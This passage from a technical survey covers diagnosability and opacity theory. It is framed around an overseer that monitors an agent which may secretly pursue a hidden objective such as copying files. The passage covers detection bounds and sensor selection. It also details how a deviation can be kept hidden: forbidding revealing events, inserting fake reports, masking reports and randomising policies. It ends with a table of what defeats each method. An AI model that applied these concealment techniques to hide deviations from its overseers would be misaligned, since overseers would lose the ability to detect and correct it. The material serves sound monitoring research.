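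The equivalence holds because the model is finite. Let x be the deviating agent's state and Z the set of normal states that fit the record. There are finitely many pairs (x, Z). If every pair has a continuation that exposes the agent, then there are a length L and a probability p > 0 such that, from any pair, the agent exposes itself within L events with probability at least p. It therefore stays hidden for kL events with probability at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. In the waiting variant, L = 4 and p = 0.1. Conversely, if some deviating run has no continuation that exposes it, the overseer's chance of detection after that run is zero.

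An agent that conceals its objective may not satisfy the condition on the probabilities. If it never copies a file while the overseer is watching, the transition from state 3 to state 4 has probability zero and the modeller should delete it. Only the waiting loop then remains after h, and the deviation is opaque. The probability of copying must also not shrink over time. If it were 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the agent would have an even chance of never copying at all. A finite Markov chain cannot represent this behaviour, because the agent would have to keep count of an unlimited number of cycles.

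### Catching an agent and clearing one

For a single overseer and a fixed delay, Bollig's result made detecting deviations and certifying past loyalty equivalent. The equivalence does not carry over to detection with probability one. *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* (Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux, 2014) gives a small example. A system chooses between two branches with equal probability, and the observer cannot see which it chose. On the correct branch it always emits the signal *a*, while on the faulty branch it emits *a* or *b* at random each time. A faulty system will eventually emit *b* with probability one, which reveals the fault. But a faulty system could also have emitted only *a* so far, so the observer can never be certain that a correct system is correct.

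The overseer can still become more confident. Suppose the agent in the waiting variant chooses once, at the start, whether to deviate, and the overseer initially considers both choices equally likely. After 44 normal cycles, the probability that the agent chose to deviate is 0.0097 / (1 + 0.0097), or about 1%. An overseer who needs certainty still cannot rule out either choice.

Assigning a probability to h also affects prediction. If the agent takes h with probability 0.01 at the start of every round, it will deviate at some point with probability one. *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction* (Haddad, 2026) sets out a probabilistic version of predictability in which loyal runs count only if their combined probability is positive. In this example, every deviation is therefore predictable from the outset, but the prediction is useless in practice because it doesn't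 indicate when the deviation will come. Bertrand and colleagues prove that testing for predictability remains NL-complete with probabilities, so it is much easier than testing for A-diagnosability.

### Why A-diagnosability is harder to test

A system fails ordinary diagnosability if its verifier contains a single endless match between a deviating run and a loyal one, even if the deviating run has probability zero. It fails A-diagnosability only if the agent has a positive probability of staying hidden forever. The agent can stay hidden even if different continuations match the observations of different loyal runs.

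The earlier agent decides between write and log before each read when loyal and after it when deviating. If every decision is a fair coin toss, any particular loyal run matches each of the deviating agent's decisions with probability ½, so that run will eventually fail to match the record. But some other loyal run always matches the record so far, so the overseer never detects the deviation.

The test therefore needs the combinations of x and Z, so Haddad builds a Markov chain whose states are these combinations, with the same probabilities as the original model. With probability one, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a *bottom component*, a group of states that can all reach one another and that the chain cannot leave. The system fails exactly when some bottom component contains a combination in which x is deviating and Z is not empty. In the waiting variant, every combination with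 a non-empty Z can lead to a copy, which permanently empties Z, so the system passes.

The chain can have exponentially many states, but a search needs to store only a few at a time, as in the test for opacity. A-diagnosability is therefore in PSPACE.

For hardness, Haddad uses a variant of the universality problem. Let N be a nondeterministic automaton in which every state is accepting and has at least one outgoing transition. N is *eventually universal* if there is a string v after which it can continue with any string at all. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete. The reduction builds an agent that makes an unseen choice at the start:

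- If the agent stays loyal, it follows the transitions of N, and the overseer sees every letter.
- If it deviates, it produces letters at random forever.

Suppose N is eventually universal. A deviating agent has a positive chance of starting with v, and a loyal agent could have produced anything it does after that, so the system is not A-diagnosable. Now suppose N is not eventually universal. After any record, some further string would rule out loyalty, and an agent that picks letters at random will eventually produce one, so the system is A-diagnosable. A fast test for A-diagnosability would therefore give a fast test for eventual universality.

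This difficulty is easy to miss. Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2014 that a published polynomial-time algorithm for A-diagnosability was wrong. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) revised algorithms from 2013 and proved the problem PSPACE-hard.

For larger models, testing A-diagnosability is similar in difficulty to testing opacity. Masopust and Yin prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for interacting modules, and PSPACE-complete if all events shared by modules are visible. Miao and colleagues prove that weak diagnosability is undecidable for Petri nets with no limit on tokens. They also show that, for a single automaton, the test has the same lower bound on running time as the test for opacity, again under the strong exponential time hypothesis.

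### Two ways to measure secrecy

Ordinary opacity fails if even one very unlikely record reveals the secret. Yin describes two common ways to add probabilities:

- The probability that the system ever reveals its secret must stay below a threshold.
- After every possible observation, the observer's probability that the system is in a secret state must stay below a threshold.

*Quantifying Opacity* (2013) makes a similar distinction. It calls a measure "liberal" if it gives the probability that an observer learns something for certain, and "restrictive" if it measures how certain the observer's information is. At their extremes, both measures coincide with ordinary opacity.

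Lefaucheux's *Approximate Diagnosis and Opacity of Stochastic Systems* illustrates the first kind of measure with a system that enters a secret branch with probability ½. On that branch it eventually emits b or c with equal probability. The non-secret branch can also emit b, but not c, so the system reveals its secret only when it emits c, which happens with probability ½ × ½ = ¼.

This number can mislead an overseer because it is small whenever the agent rarely deviates. An agent that deviates with probability 0.01 reveals a deviation with probability at most 0.01, so it would satisfy a secrecy threshold of 2% even if the overseer caught every deviation. The overseer should therefore divide this number by the probability of deviating, which gives the chance of catching an agent that has deviated. In Lefaucheux's example, this is ¼ ÷ ½ = ½.

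The modeller can compute the first measure by combining the Markov chain with the observer automaton, marking the combinations in which the estimate contains only secret states, and solving a set of linear equations for the probability of reaching a marked combination. The combined model is finite but can be exponentially large.

The second measure uses the observer's *belief*, the probability of each state given the record so far. Suppose the agent in the waiting variant takes h with probability 0.01 at the start of each round. After many normal rounds, the overseer's probability that the agent has deviated, measured at the end of a round before the agent's next chance to deviate, approaches 1/11, or about 9%. Each round without a copy makes deviation less likely, but each new round gives the agent another chance to deviate, and the two effects balance. The estimate at the end of each round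 contains both normal and deviating states from the first round on, so it does not show how the probability of deviation changes.

Haddad's lecture includes a system for which the two measures give opposite answers. It starts with an unseen choice at equal odds, and then emits a's and b's forever. A correct system emits a with probability ¾ and b with probability ¼, and in a faulty system these are reversed. Every finite record is possible in both cases, so the probability of revealing the fault with certainty is zero. But if a record has d more b's than a's, the probability that the system is correct is

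1 / (1 + 3ᵈ).

For d = 5 this is 1/244, or about 0.4%. Since d can be as large as we like, the observer's belief in a fault can exceed any threshold below one. The system is opaque in the ordinary sense, but an observer who counts letters will almost certainly find out which kind it is.

### Why a bound on belief is often undecidable

The last example also shows why the second measure is hard to check. The observer's estimate always contains the same two states, but the belief takes a different value for each whole number d. A search through beliefs may therefore never repeat, although a search through estimates eventually must.

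Yin traces the undecidability to the *emptiness problem* for probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton reads a string one letter at a time and picks its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the letter. The problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any string with a probability above a given threshold, which no algorithm can do in general.

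The connection to opacity uses an agent that picks each letter uniformly at random, shows it to the overseer, and then moves as the probabilistic automaton would on reading that letter. Because the choice of letters does not depend on the agent's state, the overseer's belief after a record w is exactly the distribution over states that the automaton has after reading w. The secret states are the automaton's accepting states. The overseer's belief that the agent is in a secret state therefore exceeds the threshold after some record exactly when the automaton accepts some string with a probability above that threshold, so no algorithm can always decide whether the bound on belief holds.

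Yin notes that researchers have responded with approximations and with conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for opacity, at some loss of precision. The undecidability applies only to guarantees about all possible records. While the agent runs, the overseer can compute its belief after each observation by multiplying a vector by a matrix once and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

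### Alarms that may be wrong

An overseer that monitors its belief can raise an alarm before it is certain. The dissertation *Failure diagnosis and prognosis in stochastic discrete-event and cyber-physical systems* describes a detector that, after each observation, updates the probability that no fault has occurred. It declares a fault once this probability falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the overseer raises the alarm only when the probability of loyalty is ε or below. A system is *ε-diagnosable* if, after every deviation, the chance that the probability of loyalty is ε or below tends to one over time. It is *AA-diagnosable* if this holds for every ε > 0. Thorsley and Teneketzis introduced AA-diagnosability together with A-diagnosability. Haddad's system with the a's and b's is AA-diagnosable because the share of b's almost certainly approaches ¾ in a faulty system, but it is not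 A-diagnosable because no finite record proves the fault.

The difficulty of testing these properties does not follow the order one might expect:

| Requirement | Property | Difficulty of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms, detection within a fixed bound | Diagnosability | NL-complete |
| No false alarms, chance of detection tends to one | A-diagnosability | PSPACE-complete |
| One fixed error tolerance ε, chance of detection tends to one | ε-diagnosability | undecidable |
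| Every error tolerance, however small | AA-diagnosability | polynomial time |
| Every error tolerance, with one deadline for all deviations | Uniform AA-diagnosability | undecidable |

The results for the last three properties come from *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems*, which settled a long-standing open question about AA-diagnosability. In *Selective Monitoring*, Grigore and Kiefer (2018) write that most of the probabilistic variants are PSPACE-complete and that AA-diagnosability is the notable exception.

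Checking a fixed tolerance is hard for the same reason as checking a bound on belief. The test has to determine whether an unlimited number of possible beliefs fall on one side of an exact threshold. If every tolerance has to work, there is no exact threshold to check, and the test only has to determine whether an endless record would distinguish deviating from loyal behaviour with probability one.

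According to Lefaucheux, it is enough to test pairs of states. Each pair consists of a deviating state and a loyal state that the agent can reach with the same record, where the loyal state lies in a bottom component, so an agent there stays loyal forever. The *distance* between the two states is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of endless records. If the distance is 1, an endless record distinguishes them with probability 1. The system fails the test if any such pair has a distance below 1, and an algorithm can check this in polynomial time. Here the result does depend on the exact probabilities. If a faulty system in Haddad's example emitted a's and b's at the same rates as a correct one, the distance would be 0 and the system would fail the test.

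A single deadline for all deviations is a stronger requirement because evidence from before a deviation can count in the agent's favour. If an agent happens to build up a long record that looks loyal before it deviates, the overseer may need a similarly long record of suspicious behaviour to outweigh it.

### How many observations a test needs

AA-diagnosability promises that the error will eventually become small, but not how soon. Statistics gives a lower limit on the number of observations. Suppose the overseer watches for a fixed period and then has to decide between two hypotheses: that the agent was loyal throughout, or that it was pursuing the hidden objective throughout. Let Q₀ be the probability distribution of the record under the first hypothesis and Q₁ its distribution under the second. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much they differ:

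KL(Q₁‖Q₀) = Σ Q₁(α) ln( Q₁(α) / Q₀(α) ),

where the sum runs over all possible records α. It is zero if the distributions are equal, and infinite if the hidden objective can produce a record that a loyal agent never would. For independent trials, the divergences of the individual trials add up.

The *Bretagnolle–Huber bound* holds for every possible decision rule:

Pr(false alarm) + Pr(miss) ≥ ½ exp( −KL(Q₁‖Q₀) ).

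The first probability assumes a loyal agent and the second a deviating one. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each record leads either to an alarm or to no alarm, so it contributes either Q₀(α) or Q₁(α) to the total error. The total is therefore at least M, the sum over all records of the smaller of the two.
2. The sum over all records of the larger of the two is at most 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ √(Q₀(α)Q₁(α)))² is then at most 2M.
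3. By Jensen's inequality, Σ √(Q₀(α)Q₁(α)) is at least exp(−KL/2). Squaring this and dividing by 2 gives the bound.

Suppose a visible event occurs in a trial with probability 0.10 if the agent is loyal and 0.12 if it pursues the hidden objective. The divergence per trial is

0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021.

For a total error of at most 5%, the number of trials n must satisfy ½ exp(−0.0021n) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln(10)/0.0021, or about 1,100. The bound also holds with Q₀ and Q₁ exchanged, which raises the minimum to 1,156 trials.

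This number of trials is necessary but not sufficient. The best rule is to count the events and raise an alarm if there are too many. This rule needs about 3,750 trials to bring the total error down to 5%, by the usual normal approximation. A loyal agent would then produce 375 events on average and a deviating one 450, and the overseer would raise the alarm above about 411. Smaller differences take far more trials to detect. If the hidden objective raised the probability only to 0.11, the first form of the bound would already require about 4,300 trials.

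For the waiting variant, the bound is much closer to the true error. The agent again chooses once, at the start, whether to deviate. A loyal agent produces n normal cycles with probability 1, and a deviating agent does so with probability 0.9ⁿ. With Q₀ and Q₁ exchanged, the divergence is −n ln 0.9, so the bound is ½ × 0.9ⁿ. The monitor that waits for a copy never raises a false alarm and misses a deviation with probability 0.9ⁿ, so its total error is twice the bound.

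When few agents have the hidden objective, most alarms can be false even if the test's total error is only 5%. Suppose one agent in a thousand has the objective, and the test has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 2.5% each. Among a million agents, it would correctly flag 975 and wrongly flag 24,975, so fewer than 4% of the alarms would be correct. An overseer who expects few agents to have the hidden objective therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate, which requires more trials.

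The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the overseer knows both probabilities. If the agent's behaviour in one trial affects the next, the overseer has to compute the divergence for whole records. For a learned agent, the available observations may not determine the probabilities.

The overseer can sometimes reduce the number of trials needed by defining normal behaviour more narrowly. If a loyal agent produced the event in only 1% of trials and a deviating one in 3%, the gap would still be two percentage points, but the minimum number of trials would fall from 1,156 to 250. More generally, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu found in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (2019) that deviations are easier to detect when the overseer specifies the expected behaviour tightly.

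## How a secret is kept, and what keeping it requires

The tests so far assume a fixed system and observer. Research on confidentiality also covers what the owner of a secret could change to make a system that fails the opacity test pass it. Yin calls this *enforcement* and sorts the methods by whether they restrict what the system does or alter what reaches the observer. Every method requires that its user control something and that the observer lack something. These conditions matter most to an overseer, because a method can't be used if the observation channel violates its conditions.

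### A user with a location to hide

A common application is protecting the location of a phone user who asks an online service for directions or nearby shops. Wu (2014), in *Verification and Enforcement of Opacity Security Properties in Discrete Event Systems*, treats the service as an observer that knows the usual walking routes, receives every query and tries to infer the user's location. Many such systems use an *anonymizer*, a trusted intermediary that replaces the exact location in each query with a larger region. Wu modelled eight locations and four regions on the central campus of the University of Michigan, and found that a sequence of regions could still reveal the exact location.

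A smaller map shows how. The user's office is in region A, and a café and a clinic are both in region B. The possible walks are:

- From home to the office, and from the office to the café or the clinic
- From home straight to the clinic
- From the café or the clinic back home

Each walk is an event, and the service sees only whether it ends in A, B, or H (home). The secret is that the user is at the clinic. If the record is A, then B, the service's estimate is {café, clinic}, so the secret is safe. If the record is only B, the estimate is {clinic}, because no other walk leads from home into region B. The region protects the user if the service receives a single query, but not if it receives all of them.

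### Restricting what happens

In supervisory control, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, a *supervisor* watches a system and forbids some of its events. It can forbid only the *controllable* events, Σ_c. The others, Σ_uc, happen regardless. The supervisor has its own view of the system, a mapping M that may differ from the observer's projection P. Formally, it is a function

S : M(L(G)) → Γ, where Γ = { γ ⊆ Σ : Σ_uc ⊆ γ }.

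After each observation, the supervisor picks a decision γ, the set of events that may happen next. L(S/G) is the set of runs that remain possible under its decisions.

On the small map, the supervisor can forbid the direct walk from home to the clinic. The user then always takes the longer route through the office, and every clinic visit gives the same record as a visit to the café. But if an ambulance might take the user straight to the clinic, that trip is uncontrollable and no supervisor can hide it.

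A supervisor could keep the secret by forbidding every run, so designers look for the largest set of runs that keeps it. A set K of runs is opaque if every secret run in K looks like some non-secret run in K, and controllable if no uncontrollable event leads out of K. The union of two sets with both properties also has both, because each secret run's match is still in the union and no uncontrollable event leads out of either set. For a supervisor that sees every event, there is therefore one largest opaque and controllable set, which contains all the others.

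A supervisor that sees less may have to choose which safe behavior to forbid. Suppose the user can safely pass through either of two gates, but passing through both reveals the secret. If the supervisor cannot see the user pass through a gate, it has to keep one of them shut, and whichever it shuts, it blocks a route that the other choice would allow.

Some kinds of secret are also harder to keep than others. Yin explains that the supervisor can protect the present location using ordinary state estimates, but must also track every delayed estimate to protect past locations. Pre-opacity is harder still, because whether an observer can foresee a secret visit depends on decisions the designer has not yet made.

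This method can prevent the agent from doing what the secret was meant to hide. In the running example, suppose the overseer sees read, write and log, and a supervisor acting for the agent can forbid only copy. As before, a log directly after a read exposes a copy. Since the supervisor cannot stop the log, it has to forbid the copy. Every remaining deviating run then has a normal record, so the deviation is opaque, but only because the agent never copies a file. The deviating agent gets stuck after its first read. In the waiting variant, it can keep going round the waiting loop and doing its assigned work, unless a read takes it to state 4.

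An overseer with these sensors has prevented the act without learning the objective. This protection lasts only while the agent has a reason to stay hidden and the overseer keeps receiving the log events.

### Whether the observer knows the policy

Suppose the user avoids the direct walk and also never goes to the café. A service that observes A, B and knows only the map still can't tell whether the user is at the café or the clinic, but a service that also knows the user's policy concludes that the user is at the clinic. Yin explains that the matching non-secret run can be any run in L(G) if the observer does not know the policy, but must be in L(S/G) if it does. A policy that forbids too much therefore leaves the secret run without a match when the observer knows the policy.

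The problem is much easier to solve when the observer does not know the supervisor's policy. The observer's estimates then depend only on the original model, so the designer can compute them first and then look for a supervisor that avoids every estimate made up only of secret states. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, report that earlier work solved this case completely for finite automata, regardless of what the supervisor and the observer can each see. Most of the literature nevertheless assumes that the observer knows the policy.

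The distinction also limits a result by Huang and colleagues, who prove that a controller can follow a secret path undetected exactly when the system is existentially opaque. The non-secret path that looks the same to the observer may be any path of the original system, including one the controller would never take. If the controller has a single fixed plan, only one path is possible, so an observer who knew the plan would also know the secret.

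### Adding and editing reports

For systems that have to run unrestricted, Wu proposes an *insertion function*, which sits between the system and the observer and adds fake reports. For example, when the user walks straight to the clinic, the phone can send a fake query from region A just before the real one from region B. The service receives A and then B, so it cannot rule out the café.

If s is the genuine record so far and e is the next genuine report, the function outputs f(s, e) = we, where w is a string of fake reports and may be empty. Wu requires two things of it:

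- Safety: the service must only ever receive records that the unedited system could have produced and that never expose the secret.
- Admissibility: the function must have a response to every genuine record, because it cannot stop the user from moving.

Wu finds such functions by treating the problem as a game in which the system chooses the next genuine report and the function answers with fake ones. The algorithm starts with all the answers that keep the record safe, then deletes every position where some genuine report would have no safe answer. Each deletion can leave other positions without an answer, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. A suitable function exists exactly when the starting position survives. For the eight campus locations and four regions, the game could have up to 5 × 2¹⁶ = 327,680 positions, but Wu's condensed version has 84.

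Wu also minimises the cost of fake queries. On the small map, each direct walk to the clinic needs one fake query, so the total grows without limit if the user keeps going there. In such cases, Wu minimises the worst-case average cost, which here is one fake query for every two genuine ones.

*Edit functions* can also erase or replace reports. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Concealability Analysis for Current-state Opacity Enforcement via Editing Functions*, consider functions that may insert only certain events and erase only certain others. If the phone can erase both B and H, a direct visit to the clinic leaves no record. If it can erase only B and insert nothing, the record shows the user returning home without having left, so the service can detect the tampering.

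To find out whether a secret can stay hidden, Peng and colleagues track two estimates at once, one held by the editor and one held by the observer. They rule out three kinds of pair:

- The observer has received an impossible record.
- Both sides are certain of the secret.
- The observer is certain of the secret, and the editor cannot exclude that it is right.

The pairs can include ones in which the observer is certain but the editor knows the observer is wrong. A suitable edit function exists if and only if some pairs remain after repeated deletion, as in Wu's game. With n states there are at most 4ⁿ pairs, or 256 for the four places on the small map.

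Duan, Hadjicostis and Li (2022), in *Event Concealment and Concealability Enforcement in Discrete Event Systems Under Partial Observation*, look for a faster test when the secret is an event. Their test runs in polynomial time, but it leaves some cases undecided because it gives separate necessary and sufficient conditions for concealment. They also point out that editing has a practical limit, because nobody can replace or insert reports from a sensor that the observer reads directly.

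### Editing that the observer knows about

Wu's safety condition is meant for a *private* insertion function, one that the observer does not know exists. Duan and colleagues make the same assumption about their observer. An observer who knows about the function can defeat it, as a variant of one of Wu's examples shows.

Suppose the small map also has a path from home to the office through a park in region C. The phone adds a fake A before each direct walk to the clinic, and a fake C before each direct walk to the office. Every record then looks like an ordinary trip by way of the office, and an unaware service can never single out the clinic. But a service that knows the function knows that a genuine trip to the office now always starts with C, so if it receives A, B without a C, the user must have walked straight to the clinic.

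Wu shows that a function that fools an informed observer does not always fool an uninformed one. Suppose the map is changed so that the clinic can be reached only through region A and the café only by the direct walk. The phone adds a fake A before each visit to the café, so every trip is recorded as A, B. A service that knows about the fake reports cannot tell the two destinations apart, but one that takes the record at face value always concludes that the user is at the clinic, and is right whenever the user goes there.

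A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the observer knows. Yin cites later work on functions that remain safe even when the observer knows them. With such a function, each edited record that could involve the secret must have at least two genuine histories that could have produced it, one of them harmless.

### Withholding reports

A *mask* fabricates nothing. It only decides which genuine reports to release. A static mask always releases the same kinds of report, and the observer may know which. The original small map, without the park, gives these results:

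| Reports released | Can the service be certain of a present clinic visit? | Of a past one? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | yes | yes |
| A, B | no | yes |
| A, H | no | yes |
| B, H | no | no |
| A | no | no |

If the phone withholds only B, the service cannot determine whether a silent user is at home or at the clinic. But when the service receives H without an A before it, it can deduce that the user has just come back from the clinic. If the phone withholds only H, an initial B reveals that the user reached the clinic, although the user may have left since.

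The mask that releases B and H withholds only the report from the office, and it protects both present and past visits. Without that report, the service can always explain a B as a trip to the café by way of the office. The mask that releases only A also works. Neither mask releases everything the other does, so a designer who wants to release as much as possible has no single best static mask here.

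A dynamic mask depends on what has happened so far. The phone could release A, B and H on trips through the office and nothing on direct visits to the clinic. Even a service that knows this rule cannot tell whether a user whose phone releases nothing is at home or at the clinic. The user loses the service only on direct visits to the clinic.

Yin distinguishes two versions of the design problem. In *dynamic sensor activation*, the phone switches its own sensors on and off, and the service receives everything the phone detects. The mask just described works this way if the phone checks only for A while the user seems to be at home, then only for B, and then only for H. The phone does not detect the direct visits either. In the *information release* problem, the phone tracks every move and selects what to pass on. This version is harder to solve because the phone and the service have different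 information. According to Yin, nobody has studied a device that does both. An overseer who selects sensors for detection has the reverse task of finding a set that leaves no such ambiguity.

### Choosing at random

An observer who knows a fixed policy can often work out which decision is in force. In *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control Using Nondeterministic Supervisors*, Xie, Yin and Li (2022) remove this advantage by letting the supervisor pick at random from a set of permitted decisions, so that the observer knows the set but not which decision was picked.

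Their main example is an abstract automaton, but its first steps work as a story about a walk. A house has a front gate and a back gate, and the service cannot see which one the user takes. From the front gate, a walk into region A ends at the clinic and a walk into region B ends at the café. From the back gate, it is the other way round. Being at home is also secret. Every fixed decision about the gates fails:

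- With both gates shut, the user can only be at home.
- With only the front gate open, A means the clinic.
- With only the back gate open, B means the clinic.
- With both open, the user can reach a lane from which the only walk leads to the clinic, and that walk produces a report of its own.

Opening one gate at random succeeds, which shows that random choice can enforce opacity in cases where no fixed policy can. After A, the user may have left by the front gate and be at the clinic, or by the back gate and be at the café. The user cannot reach the lane because the gates are never both open.

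For this to work, the supervisor must track both its own state estimate and every estimate that the observer thinks the supervisor might have. These possible estimates form a set of sets of states. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets for n states, so the construction is doubly exponential in the worst case. Four states give 65,536 possibilities, and seven give about 3 × 10³⁸.

Xie and colleagues name two situations in which randomness adds nothing. One is when the observer sees the decisions, and so learns the outcome of each random choice. The other is when the observer knows nothing about the policy and reasons from the original model regardless, so a fixed policy does just as well.

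Even where randomness helps, the observer may be almost certain of the secret. Suppose the user opens the front gate 99 times out of 100 and is equally likely to walk into A or B from either gate. After a report from A, the probability of the clinic is 99%.

### Why one case is still open

Two parties have *incomparable* observations if each sees something the other misses. According to Yin, it has been an open question for nearly two decades whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable supervisor exists when observations are incomparable and the observer knows the policy. Cui and colleagues also described the question as open in April 2026. They note that some existing methods alternate between revising the policy and revising the observer's estimates, with no guarantee of ever finishing. Other methods add assumptions about who sees what.

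The designer cannot choose the policy for each situation separately, because a decision in one situation changes what the observer can infer in another. Suppose the user's policy can depend on the weather, which the service does not know, and the user never goes to the café on rainy days. Rainy-day visits to the clinic still remain secret, because a dry-day visit to the café could produce the same record. If the user also stops going to the café on dry days, the rainy-day clinic visits are no longer secret, even though the user's behavior on rainy days has not changed.

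If the user sees everything the service sees, the user can work out what the service believes. But if the service has a camera whose images the user never sees, the user has to allow for several possible beliefs. Each of these depends on what the policy would have permitted on other runs, and the right decision on those runs depends in turn on what the service might believe there. In the cases researchers have solved, they found a finite summary of the past on which a supervisor can base all its decisions. For the general case, nobody has found such a summary or proved that no algorithm exists.

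### When the observer overhears the decisions

Cui and colleagues solve a neighbouring problem. Their observer does not know the policy in advance but overhears each decision as the supervisor issues it, for instance because the commands travel over an insecure network. It does not know which events the supervisor can see or control either. It updates its estimate in one of three ways:

- If it sees an event and hears no new decision, it moves its estimate along that event and assumes that the old decision still applies.
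- If it sees an event and hears a new decision, it moves the estimate along the event and then applies the new decision.
- If it hears only a new decision, it infers that at least one event it cannot see has happened under the old decision, and then applies the new one.

An observer that overhears the supervisor's decisions can use them to deduce the secret. In the paper's example, the observer sees a single event, which leaves seven possible states. It then hears three decisions, so at least three more events must have happened, and only states 6 and 7 are that far along. The second decision forbade the only event that leads to state 6, so the system must be in state 7, which is the secret. If the supervisor's second decision permits every event instead, state 6 remains possible and the observer can't tell which of the two states the system is in.

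This problem has a complete solution because the observer's estimate depends only on the decisions issued during the actual run, not on what the policy would have done on other runs. This removes the circularity. The supervisor tracks every combination of system state and observer's estimate that fits what it has seen, together with the current decision. The search for a policy is again a game, solved by repeatedly deleting losing positions. The algorithm finds a suitable supervisor whenever one exists, with no restriction on what either side can see or on what the supervisor can control.

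Cui and colleagues bound the number of the supervisor's possible information states by 2^(n·2ⁿ) times the number of possible decisions, where n is the number of system states. This bound grows doubly exponentially with n. For four system states, the first factor alone is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

In general, neither this observer nor one who knows the policy is better informed. This observer always knows the current decision but cannot predict the next one, while an observer who knows the policy may be unsure which decision currently applies. If the observer sees every event that the supervisor sees, this difference disappears. The algorithm then also solves the known-policy problem, without the usual requirement that the supervisor see every event it controls. The known-policy problem remains open when the observer and the supervisor each see events that the other does not.

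### What each method depends on

Yin notes that control and editing together can enforce opacity where neither can alone, so combining them may still work on a channel where one of them fails. The last column of the table applies the conditions above from the overseer's side.

| Method | What it needs | What in the observation channel removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control, known policy | Power to forbid revealing events, and enough permitted harmless runs to serve as cover | A visible event that gives the secret act away and that nobody can prevent afterwards; only giving up the act then keeps the secret |
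| Supervisory control, unknown policy | The same power, and an observer who reasons from the unrestricted model | The same kind of event, or access to the policy, which removes any cover that the policy forbids |
| Private insertion or editing | Access to reports on their way to an observer who does not suspect editing | Direct readings from the sensors that matter; knowing the function can also be enough |
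| Publicly known insertion or editing | The same access, and a harmless history behind every record that could involve the secret | Direct readings from the sensors that matter |
| Static or dynamic mask | Power to withhold genuine reports | A separate path for those reports that the owner of the secret cannot switch off |
| Randomised control | Several permitted decisions, and a choice that the observer cannot see | A view of each decision as the supervisor issues it |

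## Choosing what the overseer observes

An overseer who sets up the monitoring can decide which events to log. The log should record enough to expose every deviation and no more. Yin calls choosing these events the *sensor selection problem*. Each sensor takes up power, storage or a reviewer's time, and each report may reach someone who should not have it.

### What an extra sensor can change

Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be two sensor sets, where Σ₂ contains every event in Σ₁ and possibly more, and let P₁ and P₂ be their projections. Erasing events in two stages has the same result as erasing them all at once, so for every run s,

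P₁(s) = P₁(P₂(s)).

Two runs that look alike through the larger set therefore also look alike through the smaller one. This has two consequences:

- Adding sensors never destroys diagnosability. If detection fails with Σ₂, then for every deadline some deviating run still looks like a clean run when the deadline passes. The same two runs look alike through Σ₁, so detection fails with Σ₁ too.
- Removing sensors never destroys opacity. If every deviating run has a clean match through Σ₂, the same match works through Σ₁.

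The first result holds only if the deadline counts the agent's events, as it does in Cassez and Tripakis's *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*. If the deadline counted observations, an overseer with no sensors would pass the test, because the deadline would never arrive. Adding sensors can also increase the number of observations before detection without delaying detection. In the running example, an overseer who sees only copy detects the switch at the first observation after h. An overseer who sees everything except h detects it at the same copy event, which is then the second observation after h.

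It therefore makes sense to test the full set of available sensors first. In the waiting variant, the switch is not diagnosable even when everything except h is visible, so no subset of those sensors can make it diagnosable.

### The sixteen sensor sets of the running example

The running example has four events that could have sensors, which gives 16 possible sets. Because of monotonicity, four tests settle all of them:

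- {copy} passes, because a loyal agent never copies a file. The seven larger sets that contain copy therefore pass as well.
- {write, log} passes. A loyal agent always writes between two logs, and also before its first log. After the switch, the next visible event is a log with no write before it. {read, write, log} therefore passes too.
- {read, write} leaves the switch opaque, as the observer automaton showed. The same is therefore true of {read}, {write} and the empty set.
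- {read, log} also leaves it opaque, because both cycles appear as read, log. So does {log}.

| Visible events | Verdict | When the overseer is certain |
|---|---|---|
| copy, alone or with any of the others (8 sets) | diagnosable | second event after h |
| {write, log}, {read, write, log} | diagnosable | third event after h |
| none, {read}, {write}, {log}, {read, write}, {read, log} | opaque | never |

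The two minimal sets of sensors that work are {copy} and {write, log}. An overseer with only the copy sensor receives no reports when the agent is loyal, so it can't tell a loyal agent from a broken sensor. With {write, log}, the overseer detects disloyalty one event later, but a loyal agent still triggers reports.

A sensor is useful only if it helps the overseer tell the two cycles apart. If the overseer already sees `write`, adding `read` doesn't help, because both cycles contain one `read` per round, in the same place. Adding `log` makes every switch detectable, because the two cycles write and log in opposite orders. But neither `log` nor `write` is useful alone. If no `copy` sensor is available, a designer who starts with no sensors and adds one only when it improves the verdict will never add any.

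The overseer must also be able to tell the two events apart. If one sensor reports both write and log as "file activity", and the overseer also sees read, each round appears as a read followed by two file activities under either objective, so the switch is opaque.

An observer can sometimes detect a fault without being able to tell events apart. In one of Cassez and Tripakis's examples, a faulty system produces *a* and then *b*, while a correct one produces only *a* or only *b*. A sensor that detects just one of these events cannot reveal the fault, but one that reports both identically can, because the observer sees two events instead of one.

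### Why the smallest set is hard to find

It is easy to find a set from which no sensor can be removed without losing diagnosability. The designer starts with all the sensors, removes each one in turn, and puts it back if the diagnosability test fails. Each sensor needs only one attempt, because if the test fails without it now, it will also fail without it after further removals. With 40 candidate sensors, this takes 41 tests, including the first test of the full set. In *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003) call a selection optimal in this sense if no coarser one would suffice.

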